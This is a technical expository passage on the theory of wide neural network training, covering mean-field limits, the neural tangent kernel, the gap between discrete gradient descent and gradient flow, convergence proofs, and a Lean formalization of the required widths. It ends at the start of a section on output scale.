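Training can be solved exactly when the neurons are linear, $\sigma(z) = z$. Suppose there is one training example, with input 1 and target 1, and all weights start as independent standard normal draws. During training, $a + v$ grows by the same factor $e^{s}$ for every neuron and $a - v$ shrinks by that factor, where $s$ is the accumulated error signal. In the infinite network the output is $\sinh 2s$ and the kernel is $2\cosh 2s$. When the output reaches 1, at $s = 0.441$, $a + v$ has grown by 55%, $a - v$ has shrunk by 36%, and the kernel has risen from 2 to 2.83. With the factor $1/\sqrt{n}$ and 10,000 neurons,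 starting from zero output, fitting the same example changes $a + v$ and $a - v$ by only about 0.5% and raises the kernel from 2 to about 2.0001.

Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, put both cases in one family by multiplying the averaged output by a constant $\alpha$, where $\alpha = 1$ gives the mean-field scaling and $\alpha = \sqrt{n}$ the NTK one. For gradient flow and smooth activations, they bound the gap between the mean-field errors and those of a fixed-kernel model by a constant times $D^{3/2}t^2/\alpha$, with time measured in units that keep the speed of learning comparable. At any fixed time the gap closes as $\alpha$ grows, but the bound weakens as training continues. They conclude that, for suitable starting weights, the network shows kernel behaviour early in training and mean-field behaviour over longer times.

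### From steps to continuous time

The partial differential equation describes a flow, so its derivation drops the discrete steps just as the NTK derivation does. In their 2018 paper, Mei and colleagues bound the resulting error together with the error from finite width. They run stochastic gradient descent with one fresh example per step and assume bounded labels, bounded neuron outputs and smooth gradients. Then, with probability at least $1 - e^{-z^2}$, the expected squared error of the real network differs from that of $\rho_t$, at every step up to time $T$, by at most

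$$C e^{CT}\,\sqrt{\max(1/n,\ \varepsilon)}\;\Big[\sqrt{D + \log(n/\varepsilon)} + z\Big].$$

The bound is small only if the width is much larger than $D$ and $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/D$. It also grows exponentially with training time. Mei and colleagues do not expect to improve this growth in general, because their assumptions allow unstable dynamics.

In *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018) take the width to infinity and the step size to zero at the same time. They keep $\eta$ fixed and set $\varepsilon = \eta/n$, so widening the network shrinks the steps, and one unit of time consists of $n$ steps. Their proof does not need bounded gradients, but it gives no rate of convergence. On MNIST, histograms of the trained output weights were nearly identical for networks with 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000 hidden neurons.

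The bound in the 2019 paper treats width and step size separately. If the output weights stay fixed during training, the error is at most

$$K e^{KT}\left[\frac{\sqrt{\log n} + z}{\sqrt{n}} + \Big(\sqrt{D + \log n} + z\Big)\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\right].$$

The number of neurons needed no longer depends on the dimension $D$, but the step size $\varepsilon$ must still be much smaller than $1/D$. If training also updates the output weights, the exponent $KT$ becomes $KT^3$.

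The proof shows why the dimension remains. It goes from the infinite network to the real one in four stages and bounds each one separately. The table leaves out constants, the factor $e^{KT}$ and the terms in $z$.

| Change | Error bound |
|---|---|
| From the distribution to $n$ independent neurons that move as they would in the infinite network | $\sqrt{\log(nT)/n}$ |
| From independent neurons to neurons that influence each other | $\sqrt{\log(nT)/n}$ |
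| From gradient flow to gradient descent with the exact gradient | $\varepsilon$ |
| From the exact gradient to one example per step | $\sqrt{T\varepsilon\,(D + \log n)}$ |

The third row gives the discretization error, which depends on neither the dimension nor the width. As in the estimate for Euler's method, the errors of the separate steps add up to a displacement of order $T\varepsilon$. Displaced neurons have slightly wrong velocities, which displace them further. Gronwall's lemma, a standard inequality for such feedback, bounds the resulting error by $Ke^{KT}\varepsilon$. The dimension enters only in the last row, through the noise in a gradient estimated from a single example. Making $\varepsilon$ 100 times smaller reduces the bound on the discretization error by a factor of 100 and the bound on the noise by a factor of 10.

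Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden use formal asymptotic arguments, not full proofs, to study how far a finite-width network deviates from the mean-field limit. They find that at any finite time, the output fluctuates around the mean-field prediction by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Under certain conditions, the fluctuations shrink to order $1/n$ late in training. Stochastic gradient descent can also reach order $1/n$ with batches of about $n^2$ examples, but batches of about $n$ examples leave an error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$.

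### Whether the neurons reach the best solution

The output is linear in $\rho$, so the squared error is convex in $\rho$, but that alone doesn't guarantee that training finds the minimum. Gradient descent has to move neurons continuously, so it can't take them from one place and put them down in another, as convex optimization over distributions could. If the neurons form two separate clusters, neither can gain neurons from the other while they stay apart. The 2018 paper by Mei and colleagues includes a case in which training fails for this kind of reason. They trained 800 neurons with a non-monotone activation to distinguish two Gaussian distributions with the same mean and different variances. As the equation predicted, the network reached a low error from one scale of starting weights and settled at a high error from another.

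Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, proved that gradient flow avoids such traps under certain conditions. The theorem has two main assumptions besides a smooth convex loss:

- The neuron's output is homogeneous in its weights. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU neuron by 2, for example, multiplies its output by 4.
- The starting distribution covers every direction. A uniform distribution on a sphere around zero satisfies this. The general condition is that any continuous path from a small sphere to a larger one must meet the support of the distribution.

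If the distribution $\rho_t$ then converges, its limit is a global minimum of the loss. For finite networks whose starting weights approximate such a distribution, the loss approaches the global minimum as width and training time both go to infinity, in either order. A second version of the result covers sigmoid neurons, which are homogeneous only in the output weight. In this version, the output weights can start at zero, as long as the hidden weights cover the whole space.

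The proof uses the function $\Psi$, which is negative in some direction whenever the neurons have come to rest at a distribution that is not optimal. Adding a neuron in that direction would lower the loss. Because of homogeneity, any neuron already pointing that way keeps growing, and the network leaves the bad solution. Such neurons exist because the initial distribution covered all directions and a continuous flow preserves that coverage. The network in the failed experiment had no trainable output weights, so it was not homogeneous and the theorem did not apply to it.

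Chizat and Bach's guarantee applies only if the flow converges. They could not rule out that it never does, though they consider this unlikely in practice. They assume continuous time and exact gradients, and they give neither a sufficient width nor a training time. Covering every direction, as the guarantee requires, takes infinitely many neurons. For the ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, the flow in the usual weights is not well defined, so they prove the result for a modified network in which signed squares replace the hidden weights and the output weights are fixed signs. Their experiments suggest that moderate widths are enough. When a ReLU network with four neurons generated the labels, training failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and with 100.

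Adding noise can also lead training to a global minimum. If every update includes a little Gaussian noise and a pull towards zero, the equation gains a diffusion term. Mei and colleagues proved in 2018 that its solution then converges to the unique minimum of a regularized loss, without the homogeneity assumption. The convergence time does not depend on the width, but it may grow exponentially with $D$. The theorem requires a width and a number of steps per unit of time that are exponential in the convergence time.

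### Solving the equation

Kernel regression has a closed-form solution, but the mean-field equation describes a density in $D$ dimensions. For 784-pixel images, $D = 785$, far too many dimensions for a grid. Mei and colleagues used symmetry to solve their examples. When the two Gaussians look the same in every direction, only the length of each $v_j$ matters, and the equation becomes one-dimensional. Its solution closely matched histograms from an actual network with 800 neurons and 40 inputs.

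In a harder version of the task, the two variances differ only within an unknown subspace that the network has to find. For ReLU neurons with biases, the limit reduces to an equation in four variables: the output weight, the bias, and the lengths of the components of $v$ inside and outside the subspace. The equation's solution reproduced the long plateaus in the loss curve. For a simpler activation function, they proved that training reaches a near-optimal error with a number of examples that is proportional to the input dimension and does not depend on the network's width. Their 2018 proof also required a width proportional to the dimension, but the 2019 bounds reduced the required width to a constant. On some tasks where neurons have to find the relevant directions, a fixed kernel needs more data than a trained network.

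Explicit solutions are still known for only a few limiting regimes, according to *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026). Yarotsky and colleagues expand the loss in powers of training time and sum the series by solving another, simpler differential equation. They obtain a complete solution for a model that learns to factorize the identity matrix, as both the matrix and the number of factors grow.

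### Deep networks

Using the factor $1/n$ in every layer of a deep network does not work. A neuron in the second hidden layer would receive $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j W_{ij}\,\sigma(h_j)$, where $h_j$ is the input to neuron $j$ in the layer below. The weights start as independent random numbers with mean zero, so the terms mostly cancel and the neuron's input is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. At a width of 10,000, each additional layer passes on about 1% of the signal. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (Yao, Wu and Gao, 2025) describes how standard mean-field scaling makes signals or gradients vanish in deep networks.

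In a network with one hidden layer, every weight belongs to one neuron, but a weight between two hidden layers belongs to a pair of neurons, which complicates the particle picture. *Mean Field Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends the limit to three layers and then to any fixed number of layers. In these deeper networks, a single distribution of neurons is no longer enough, because the output depends on whole paths of representative weights from input to output.

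Bordelon and Pehlevan took another approach in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022). They used dynamical mean-field theory, which physicists developed for systems with random interactions. They keep $1/\sqrt{n}$ between hidden layers, so the signal doesn't vanish, and scale the output by $1/n$. Averaging over the random starting weights leaves an expression that depends on the neurons only through a few kinds of averages. One is the inner product of a layer's activations on two examples at two training times, and another is the same quantity for the gradients passed backwards. Cross terms between activations and gradients also appear, because the same weight matrix carries signals forwards and backwards.

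At infinite width these averages stop being random, and each neuron in a layer behaves like an independent sample of one random process. The averages and the process determine each other, so one can solve for both by guessing the averages, simulating many sample neurons, recomputing the averages and repeating until they settle. The result gives the tangent kernel at every moment of training. This takes a lot of computation, since with 100 examples and 100 time points, one table of inner products for one layer has 100 million entries. The theory also uses gradient flow, so it has a discretization error too. Yao and colleagues call the theory a physics-inspired heuristic.

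More recent work lets the depth go to infinity as well. It concerns residual networks, or ResNets, in which each block of layers adds a small correction to a running vector. If there are $L$ blocks and each correction shrinks like $1/L$, the network resembles Euler's method for a differential equation with depth in the role of time. Chizat showed in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (2025) that such a network behaves as if it were infinitely wide, whatever its actual width. The random starting weights of successive blocks average out along the depth, so the total number of hidden neurons in all blocks matters more than the number in each. With $M$ hidden neurons per block and a running vector of fixed size, the error is of order

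$$\frac{1}{L} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{LM}}.$$

The $1/L$ is a discretization error from treating depth as continuous. Training still uses ordinary gradient steps, and the theorem compares the real and limiting networks after a fixed number of them.

*ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* (Chaintron, Chizat and Maass, 2026) extended the result to running vectors whose size $E$ also grows. The error is of order $1/L + \sqrt{E/(LM)} + 1/\sqrt{E}$. For $L = 100$ blocks, $M = 4{,}000$ hidden neurons per block and $E = 1{,}000$, the three terms are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.03, ignoring constants. Increasing $E$ alone reduces the last term but raises the middle one. The analysis also applies formally to transformers, the architecture of current language models, if the vectors that their attention layers compare stay bounded in size.

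Yao and colleagues studied residual blocks with a single weight matrix and corrections that shrink like $1/\sqrt{L}$. The forward and backward passes use the same matrix, which correlates activations with gradients. Before training, this correlation vanishes as the width grows. Training creates a new correlation that remains even at infinite width, but each block contributes only about $1/L^2$ to it, so the total disappears as the network gets deeper. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by giving the backward pass an independent copy of the starting weights. At moderate depth, the training curves with and without the copy nearly coincided for these residual networks, but not for deep networks without residual connections.

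In the same experiments, the distance to the limit shrank roughly like $1/L + 1/n$, which suggests that the order in which width and depth go to infinity does not matter. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) proves this for residual networks without nonlinearities and shows that finite depth causes an error in the gradients of order at most $1/\sqrt{L}$.

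## From flow back to steps: gradient descent in the kernel regime (2018 to 2026)

Jacot and colleagues' theorem and the mean-field equation both describe a flow, and under the mean-field bounds the error from ignoring the separate steps can grow exponentially with training time. In the kernel regime, several proofs since 2018 analyze the steps directly, without using the flow. This is possible because gradient descent on a model that is linear in its weights has an exact solution for any step size, and a wide enough network stays close to that solution.

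### One update of a wide network

Let $r_k$ be the vector of errors after $k$ steps. The next update moves the weights by $-\eta g$, where $g = \nabla L(w_k)$. Expanding the output on example $i$ to second order in this movement gives

$$r_{k+1,i} = r_{k,i} - \eta \sum_{j=1}^{m} \Theta_k(x_i, x_j)\, r_{k,j} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^\top \nabla^2 f(x_i)\, g + \dots$$

Here $\Theta_k$ is the kernel at the current weights, and $\nabla^2 f(x_i)$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The first two terms sum to $(I - \eta\Theta_k)\, r_k$, the recursion that Kalvankar derives without taking a limit in $\eta$. This recursion is exact for a linearized network, so the remaining term is part of the linearization error.

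This term shrinks as the network widens. For a smooth nonlinearity, $\nabla^2 f$ is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, apart from logarithmic factors in deep networks. The squared length of the gradient is $r_k^\top \Theta_k\, r_k$, which does not grow with the width. The second-order term is thus at most of order $\eta^2 \|r_k\|^2/\sqrt{n}$, and it fades as the errors shrink. The kernel also drifts from its starting value by at most order $1/\sqrt{n}$. At infinite width, both effects disappear and

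$$r_k = (I - \eta\Theta)^k\, r_0.$$

The step size remains in this formula, so widening the network does nothing to the discretization error.

The network of linear neurons from the mean-field section shows both effects with exact numbers. It has one training example with input 1 and target 1, and its output is now $f = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_j a_j v_j$. Multiplying out one update gives

$$r_{k+1} = (1 - \eta\Theta_k)\, r_k + \frac{\eta^2 r_k^2 f_k}{n}, \qquad \Theta_{k+1} = \Theta_k\Big(1 + \frac{\eta^2 r_k^2}{n}\Big) - \frac{4\eta\, r_k f_k}{n}.$$

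Suppose the width is 100, the output starts at 0, the kernel starts at 2 and $\eta = 0.25$. After two steps of gradient descent, the network's error is −0.2498 and the linearized network's error is exactly −0.25. Gradient flow on the linearized network has an error of −0.368 at the same time. Increasing the width from 100 to 10,000 makes the gap between the network and the linearized network, about 0.0002, a hundred times smaller. The gap between gradient descent and gradient flow on the linearized network stays at 0.118.

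### Steps and flow compared

With a fixed kernel, $k$ steps of gradient descent multiply an error pattern of eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $(1 - \eta\lambda)^k$, while the flow multiplies it by $e^{-\eta\lambda k}$. In the ReLU example with two inputs at 90 degrees, the error common to both examples had eigenvalue 1.159, and the difference between their errors had eigenvalue 0.841. The table gives the fraction of each pattern that remains after training.

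| Step size | Steps | Common error, gradient descent | Common error, flow | Difference, gradient descent | Difference, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.292 | 0.314 | 0.415 | 0.431 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.159 | 0.314 | 0.159 | 0.431 |
| 1.8 | 1 | −1.086 | 0.124 | −0.514 | 0.220 |

With steps of 0.1, gradient descent stays close to the flow. A single step of size 1 overshoots on the error component common to both examples. For targets of 1 and 0, the step gives outputs of 1.000 and 0.159, while the flow gives 0.627 and 0.059. The step fits the first example exactly because the kernel of that input with itself is 1, and it moves the second output by the kernel entry between the two inputs.

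A step size of 1.8 is above the stability limit for the common error, which is $2/1.159 = 1.726$. After ten such steps the common error is 2.3 times its starting size, while the flow has reduced it to less than a billionth. In a network of finite width, the second-order terms can sometimes stop this growth, but with a fixed kernel it continues indefinitely.

For small steps, a short calculation gives the size of the gap. The logarithm of $1 - \eta\lambda$ is approximately $-\eta\lambda - (\eta\lambda)^2/2$. After a time $t = k\eta$, gradient descent therefore leaves a fraction of about $e^{-\lambda t}\,(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\eta\lambda \cdot \lambda t)$, which makes the gap

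$$e^{-\lambda t} - (1 - \eta\lambda)^k \approx \frac{\eta\lambda}{2}\; \lambda t\, e^{-\lambda t}.$$

The function $\lambda t\, e^{-\lambda t}$ peaks at $t = 1/\lambda$ with the value $1/e$, so the largest gap is $\eta\lambda/(2e)$, or about $0.18\,\eta\lambda$. For the common error with steps of 0.1, this predicts a largest gap of 0.021, and the actual maximum is 0.022, after eight steps. The error is always smaller under gradient descent than under the flow here, because $1 - \eta\lambda$ is smaller than $e^{-\eta\lambda}$.

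The gap is largest for the patterns the network learns fastest. In the experiment by Jacot and colleagues on 512 digits, the two largest eigenvalues were 0.0457 and 0.00108. At a step size of 1, the peak gaps would be about 0.008 and 0.0002. This step size is far below the stability limit, which would be about 44, so the flow approximates such a run well.

The gap also closes again. For a new input, the prediction after $k$ steps is

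$$f_k(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x, X)\,\Theta^{-1}\big(I - (I - \eta\Theta)^k\big)\big(y - f_0(X)\big).$$

At any stable step size, $(I - \eta\Theta)^k$ goes to zero as $k$ grows, so the formula approaches the same final prediction as the flow. In the kernel regime, the step size therefore affects the predictions during training, including those from stopping early, but not the function that a fully trained network computes. If the kernel changes during training, the step size can also affect the final function, because different paths through weight space can end at different minima.

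### Proofs for two-layer networks

The recursion settles the matter for a fixed kernel. A proof about a real network must also show that its kernel stays nearly fixed under steps of positive size. Du and colleagues did this in 2018 for the two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights of +1 or −1, training only the hidden weights. Let $\lambda_0$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix for the hidden weights. For a fixed probability of failure, their theorem requires a width of order $m^6/\lambda_0^4$ and a step size of at most order $\lambda_0/m^2$, and it guarantees that

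$$\|r_k\|^2 \le \Big(1 - \frac{\eta\lambda_0}{2}\Big)^k \|r_0\|^2$$

at every step. Their theorem for the flow requires the same width and guarantees $\|r(t)\|^2 \le e^{-\lambda_0 t}\,\|r(0)\|^2$. The guaranteed rate for steps is about half as fast. That is a cost of the proof technique, since with a fixed kernel small steps run slightly ahead of the flow.

The proof is by induction on the steps. If the errors have shrunk at the stated rate so far, the step lengths form a geometric series, and no neuron has moved further than $R = 4\sqrt{m}\,\|r_0\|/(\sqrt{n}\,\lambda_0)$. A ReLU neuron can switch between active and inactive on an input $x$ only if its starting value $v \cdot x$ was within $R$ of zero. For a standard normal start and an input of length 1, the probability of this is at most $0.8R$, so few neurons can switch. The outputs of the others change exactly linearly with their weights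 and produce the kernel term. The neurons that switch add a small correction.

One term in this calculation has no counterpart in the flow:

$$\|r_{k+1}\|^2 = \|r_k\|^2 + 2\, r_k \cdot (r_{k+1} - r_k) + \|r_{k+1} - r_k\|^2.$$

The middle term is about $-2\eta\, r_k^\top \Theta_k\, r_k$, which reduces the squared error by at least $\eta\lambda_0\|r_k\|^2$ before the correction for switching neurons. The last term is quadratic in the step, and Du and colleagues bound it by $\eta^2 m^2 \|r_k\|^2$. The middle term outweighs this bound only if $\eta$ is small compared with $\lambda_0/m^2$, hence the condition on the step size.

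That step-size condition is far stricter than stability requires. For $m$ inputs of length 1, every diagonal entry of the hidden-weight kernel is 1/2, so the eigenvalues add up to $m/2$. The largest is therefore at most $m/2$, and the smallest is at most 1/2. With 1,000 examples, the stability limit $2/\lambda_{\max}$ is at least 0.004, whereas $\lambda_0/m^2$ is at most $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The width condition is similarly excessive, since the factor $m^6$ alone is $10^{18}$ here.

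Even so, this theorem goes beyond Jacot and colleagues' result, which covers training only up to a fixed time and assumes a smooth nonlinearity. The induction here covers any number of steps, because the errors shrink fast enough to keep the total movement of the weights finite. Discrete steps also avoid a technical problem with the flow. The ReLU's slope jumps at zero, so, as Du and colleagues note, the flow is strictly a differential inclusion, in which the velocity at a jump may take a range of values. The discrete update needs only a convention for the slope at zero.

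### Proofs for deep networks

In a deep network, changing an early layer alters the input of every later one, and a crude bound on the effect grows exponentially with depth. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* avoids this growth for ReLU networks with $L$ layers. The required width is polynomial in the number of examples, $L$ and $1/s$, where $s$ is the smallest distance between two inputs. The number of steps is polynomial in the same quantities, multiplied by $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for a target error $\varepsilon$.

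The argument uses two bounds that hold near the random starting weights. The first is that the squared length of the gradient is at least proportional to the loss, so gradient descent cannot stall there at a point with positive loss. The second limits how far the loss after a finite step can exceed the value predicted from the gradient. The textbook version of this second bound requires a twice-differentiable loss, which a ReLU network does not have. The bound used here has an extra term for the kinks of the ReLU, which matters less as the network widens. Together, the two bounds imply that each sufficiently small step removes a fixed fraction of the loss, and that training ends before the weights leave the region where the bounds hold.

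The same result holds for stochastic gradient descent, and the number of steps depends on the target accuracy in the same way. A sufficiently wide network can fit every example at once, and at such a solution the gradient of every batch is zero, so the noise from sampling batches vanishes as the errors do. Without such a solution, this noise normally stops the loss from falling below some positive level when the step size is fixed, even on a convex problem.

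A further theorem compares the network with its linearization at every point near the initial weights, so it applies to full steps, random batches and the flow. If the change in each weight matrix has spectral norm at most $\omega$, meaning that it stretches any vector by a factor of at most $\omega$, then the output of a ReLU network differs from that of its linearization by at most order $\omega^{4/3}\sqrt{n}$, ignoring depth and logarithms. Training changes the weights by $\omega$ of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, which gives an error bound of order $n^{-1/6}$. For smooth nonlinearities the corresponding bound is of order $n^{-1/2}$. To make the bound ten times smaller, a smooth network must be 100 times wider and a ReLU network a million times wider. These are worst-case bounds, and ReLU networks may do better in practice.

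*Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, from the same month, covers full-batch gradient descent with the squared loss and smooth nonlinearities. Its bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with depth for plain networks and polynomially for residual ones, which suggests that deep networks are trainable because of residual connections. *A Convergence Theory* disputes this for the ReLU, since its bounds are polynomial in depth for both kinds of network. It does not specify the polynomials, and it says they are too large to apply directly to practical networks. Most of their size comes from handling the kinks of the ReLU in the worst case.

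### A threshold for the step size

The convergence proofs show that the training loss goes to zero. The practical value of the kernel theory depends on a stronger claim, that the network makes nearly the same predictions as its linearization throughout training. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved this for gradient descent with the squared loss. Their theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth whose hidden layers all have the same width $n$ and widen together. The nonlinearity must have a bounded slope that itself changes at a bounded rate, and the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ of the limiting kernel matrix must be positive. If

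$$\eta < \frac{2}{\lambda_{\min} + \lambda_{\max}},$$

the outputs of the network and its linearization differ by order $1/\sqrt{n}$ at most, at every step and on every input of length up to 1. The kernel drifts by no more than the same order. The result also holds in the ordinary parameterization, where the step size has to shrink in proportion to $1/n$.

The proof handles a finite step without dropping any terms. Let row $i$ of the matrix $J_k$ be the gradient of the output on example $i$ at step $k$, and let $\bar J_k$ be the average of these gradients along the straight line from $w_k$ to $w_{k+1}$. Then

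$$r_{k+1} = \big(I - \eta\, \bar J_k J_k^\top\big)\, r_k$$

holds exactly for any step size. (Lee and colleagues use a single intermediate point, but with several examples it takes the average to make the identity exact.) If the weights barely move, $\bar J_k J_k^\top$ is close to the limiting kernel matrix $\Theta$.

Below the threshold, multiplying an error vector by $I - \eta\Theta$ scales its length by at most $1 - \eta\lambda_{\min}$. In a network of finite width, the kernel at the start differs from $\Theta$. In the proof, this difference can remove up to a third of the reduction $\eta\lambda_{\min}$, and the kernel's drift during training can remove up to another third. Each step therefore still scales the error by at most $1 - \eta\lambda_{\min}/3$. This limits how far the weights can move, which keeps the drift small.

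The threshold is lower than the stability limit $2/\lambda_{\max}$. In the example with two inputs at 90 degrees, the eigenvalues add up to 2, so the threshold is 1, while the limit is 1.726. At the threshold, each step multiplies the common error by −0.159 and the difference by 0.159. This step size gives the best worst-case progress per step, like the $2/13$ in the quadratic with two weights. Above it, the pattern with the largest eigenvalue overshoots so much that it becomes the slowest to shrink, but it still shrinks as long as $\eta$ is below $2/\lambda_{\max}$. The three-part argument seems to work there too, with $2 - \eta\lambda_{\max}$ in place of $\eta\lambda_{\min}$, so the proof probably doesn't need the lower threshold, although the required width grows without limit as $\eta$ approaches $2/\lambda_{\max}$.

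In practice this restricts the step size only slightly. The threshold is always at least half the stability limit, and it is close to that limit when the smallest eigenvalue is much smaller than the largest. For the 512 digits, the third eigenvalue is only 1.7% of the first, so the threshold and the limit differ by less than 2%.

Lee and colleagues write out the last stage of the proof, the comparison with the linearized network, for the flow, and they note that gradient descent works similarly. The discrete version is short. Let $e_k$ be the difference between the training errors of the two networks, let $\Theta_0$ be the network's own kernel at the start, and let $C/\sqrt{n}$ bound the drift of $\bar J_k J_k^\top$ away from it. Subtracting the two recursions gives

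$$e_{k+1} = (I - \eta\Theta_0)\, e_k - \eta\,\big(\bar J_k J_k^\top - \Theta_0\big)\, r_k.$$

With $\gamma = 1 - \eta\lambda_{\min}/3$, the second term has a length of at most $\eta C \gamma^k \|r_0\|/\sqrt{n}$, and the first shrinks earlier differences by at least $\gamma$ per step. Adding up the contributions gives

$$\|e_k\| \le \frac{\eta\, C\, \|r_0\|}{\sqrt{n}}\; k\, \gamma^{k-1} \le \frac{3\, C\, \|r_0\|}{\lambda_{\min}\sqrt{n}}.$$

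The step size cancels in the last bound because each larger step adds more error, but training needs fewer of them. For stable training in the kernel regime, the bound on the linearization error therefore depends on the width but not on the step size. The discretization error, about $0.18\,\eta\lambda$, grows with the step size and does not depend on the width. Predicting a finite network from the limiting kernel, instead of its own starting kernel, adds another error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the random starting weights.

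The recursion also extends to momentum, a common variant in which each update repeats a fraction $\beta$ of the previous one. For the linearized network, Lee and colleagues give

$$f_{k+1} = f_k - \eta\,\Theta_0\, r_k + \beta\,(f_k - f_{k-1}).$$

The continuous counterpart of gradient descent with heavy-ball momentum is the equation of a damped oscillator, in which each step advances time by $\sqrt{\eta}$ instead of $\eta$. The discrete recursion is stable when $\eta\lambda_{\max} < 2(1 + \beta)$, so the usual choice of $\beta = 0.9$ raises the stability limit on $\eta$ from $2/\lambda_{\max}$ to $3.8/\lambda_{\max}$. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, the linearized network has no closed-form solution even in continuous time, but one can still compute its training by running the updates or solving the flow numerically.

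### The machine-checked theorem and its widths

The constants in these theorems are mostly implicit. Lee and colleagues prove that some sufficient width exists, and the polynomials for deep ReLU networks remain unspecified. Zhu's formalization of November 2026 gives every constant, because Lean accepts a proof only if all the conditions fit together. The formalization covers gradient flow, but its argument has the same structure as the discrete proofs.

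The theorem concerns the two-layer network with fixed biases from the section on the 2018 theorem. The nonlinearity must be smooth and bounded, which allows the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent but not the ReLU. The hidden weights can come from any probability distribution. Hidden neurons come in identical pairs with output weights of +1 and −1, so the untrained network outputs exactly zero and there is no random starting function to account for.

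The proof assumes that the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ of the limiting kernel matrix is positive, which is false for some distributions of the starting weights. If all hidden weights of a tanh network start at zero, the kernel reduces to the inner product of the inputs, and its matrix has a zero eigenvalue whenever there are more examples than input dimensions. When the weights are Gaussian and no two inputs are parallel, earlier theorems guarantee that $\lambda_0$ is positive, but Zhu has not formalized them.

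The main difficulty is a circular dependence. The kernel stays nearly constant if the weights move little, the weights move little if the errors shrink quickly, and the errors shrink quickly if the kernel stays nearly constant. The version that Zhu first submitted for review assumed the bound on the weights' movement, and the final version derives it with a first-exit argument. If some neuron eventually moved further than the allowed distance, there would be a first moment at which a neuron reached that distance. Until then, every neuron would be within bounds, so the kernel would be nearly constant and the errors would shrink exponentially. Its total movement up to that moment would then be strictly less than the allowed distance, which contradicts the neuron having reached it.

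The inductions of Du and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues serve the same purpose for discrete steps, but they must also bound the length of the next step. A continuous path has to touch the boundary before it can cross it, whereas a single update could jump over it. The sequence of updates always exists and is unique, so the discrete proofs don't have to establish either fact, as Zhu did for the flow.

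The theorem sets one kind of condition on the width to ensure that the random starting kernel is close to its limit, and another to ensure that it stays close during training. Zhu evaluated both for tanh networks with Gaussian hidden weights, random inputs of length 1 and a failure probability of 1%. Each range of widths runs from the width at the median $\lambda_0$ to the width at the smallest $\lambda_0$ over ten random sets of inputs.

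| | 16 examples in 8 dimensions | 32 examples in 16 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ | 0.048 to 0.066 | 0.054 to 0.086 |
| Width for the kernel to start close to its limit | 1.8 to 2.7 × 10⁸ | 3.9 to 9.0 × 10⁸ |
| Width for the kernel to stay close | 2.5 to 5.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.0 to 5.5 × 10¹⁶ |

At the smaller end, a network for 16 examples has about 20 quadrillion weights, thousands of times as many as the largest language models. Yet in Lee and colleagues' experiments, networks with 2,048 neurons per layer already followed their linearizations closely.

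The definitions in the Lean code show where the large numbers come from. For tanh, inputs of length 1 and labels of size 1, the second condition works out at roughly

$$n > 450{,}000\; \frac{m^4}{\lambda_0^4},$$

so doubling the number of examples or halving the eigenvalue multiplies the required width by 16. The proof lets the kernel matrix change by no more than $\lambda_0/4$, and it assumes that the changes from all neurons and all pairs of examples push in the same harmful direction. With 16 examples and $\lambda_0 = 0.048$, that leaves each neuron a distance of about 0.00005 to move, and it takes some $10^{15}$ neurons to fit the labels with movements that small. In a real network, many of the changes would cancel.

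Writing out the proof also revealed a loose bound that is easier to tighten. To show that the starting kernel is close to its limit, the theorem uses a standard inequality for sums of random matrices and a crude estimate of their variance. A sharper, classical estimate reduces the width needed for a comparable requirement by a factor of 36 to 53 with 16 examples and 94 to 121 with 32. Zhu has not yet used it in the main theorem. Doing so would not lower the total width, because the condition on the drift already needs a width millions of times larger.

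### How to measure the distance that the weights move

The usual bound on the linearization error is half the largest second derivative of the output times the squared distance the weights have moved. Both factors depend on how one measures distance in weight space. One example explains Zhu's finding that the argument works with the Euclidean length of the weight change but not with the largest change in any single weight.

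In a tanh network whose hidden weights and biases are all zero, suppose every output weight changes by 1 and every hidden weight vector changes by a unit vector in the direction of the input $x$. The second-order change in the output on $x$ is $\sqrt{n}\,\|x\|$. Measured by the largest change in any single neuron's weights, this movement has size 1, so the second derivative grows like $\sqrt{n}$. The squared Euclidean length of the whole change is $2n$, so the second derivative shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ when distance is Euclidean.

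During training, the Euclidean length of the change stays bounded as the network widens, so the Euclidean version gives a linearization error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. With the other measure, a bound on movement that does not depend on the width gives an error bound of order $\sqrt{n}$, which is useless. The tighter bound in Zhu's theorem removes this problem. It limits each neuron's movement to order $1/\sqrt{n}$, and $\sqrt{n}$ times the square of that is again $1/\sqrt{n}$. The Lean code contains the Euclidean version as a separate result that assumes the errors decay, and Zhu has not yet connected it to the main theorem.

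## What decides whether the kernel moves: output scale, width and depth (2018 to 2026)

Proofs of the kernel regime assume a network so wide that its weights hardly need to move. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) that this behavior depends on the scale of the model's output, and that width is only one way to achieve it. With the right scale, even a model with a single weight trains like its linearization. They call it lazy training when the loss falls a long way while the model's derivatives barely change.

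### The output scale

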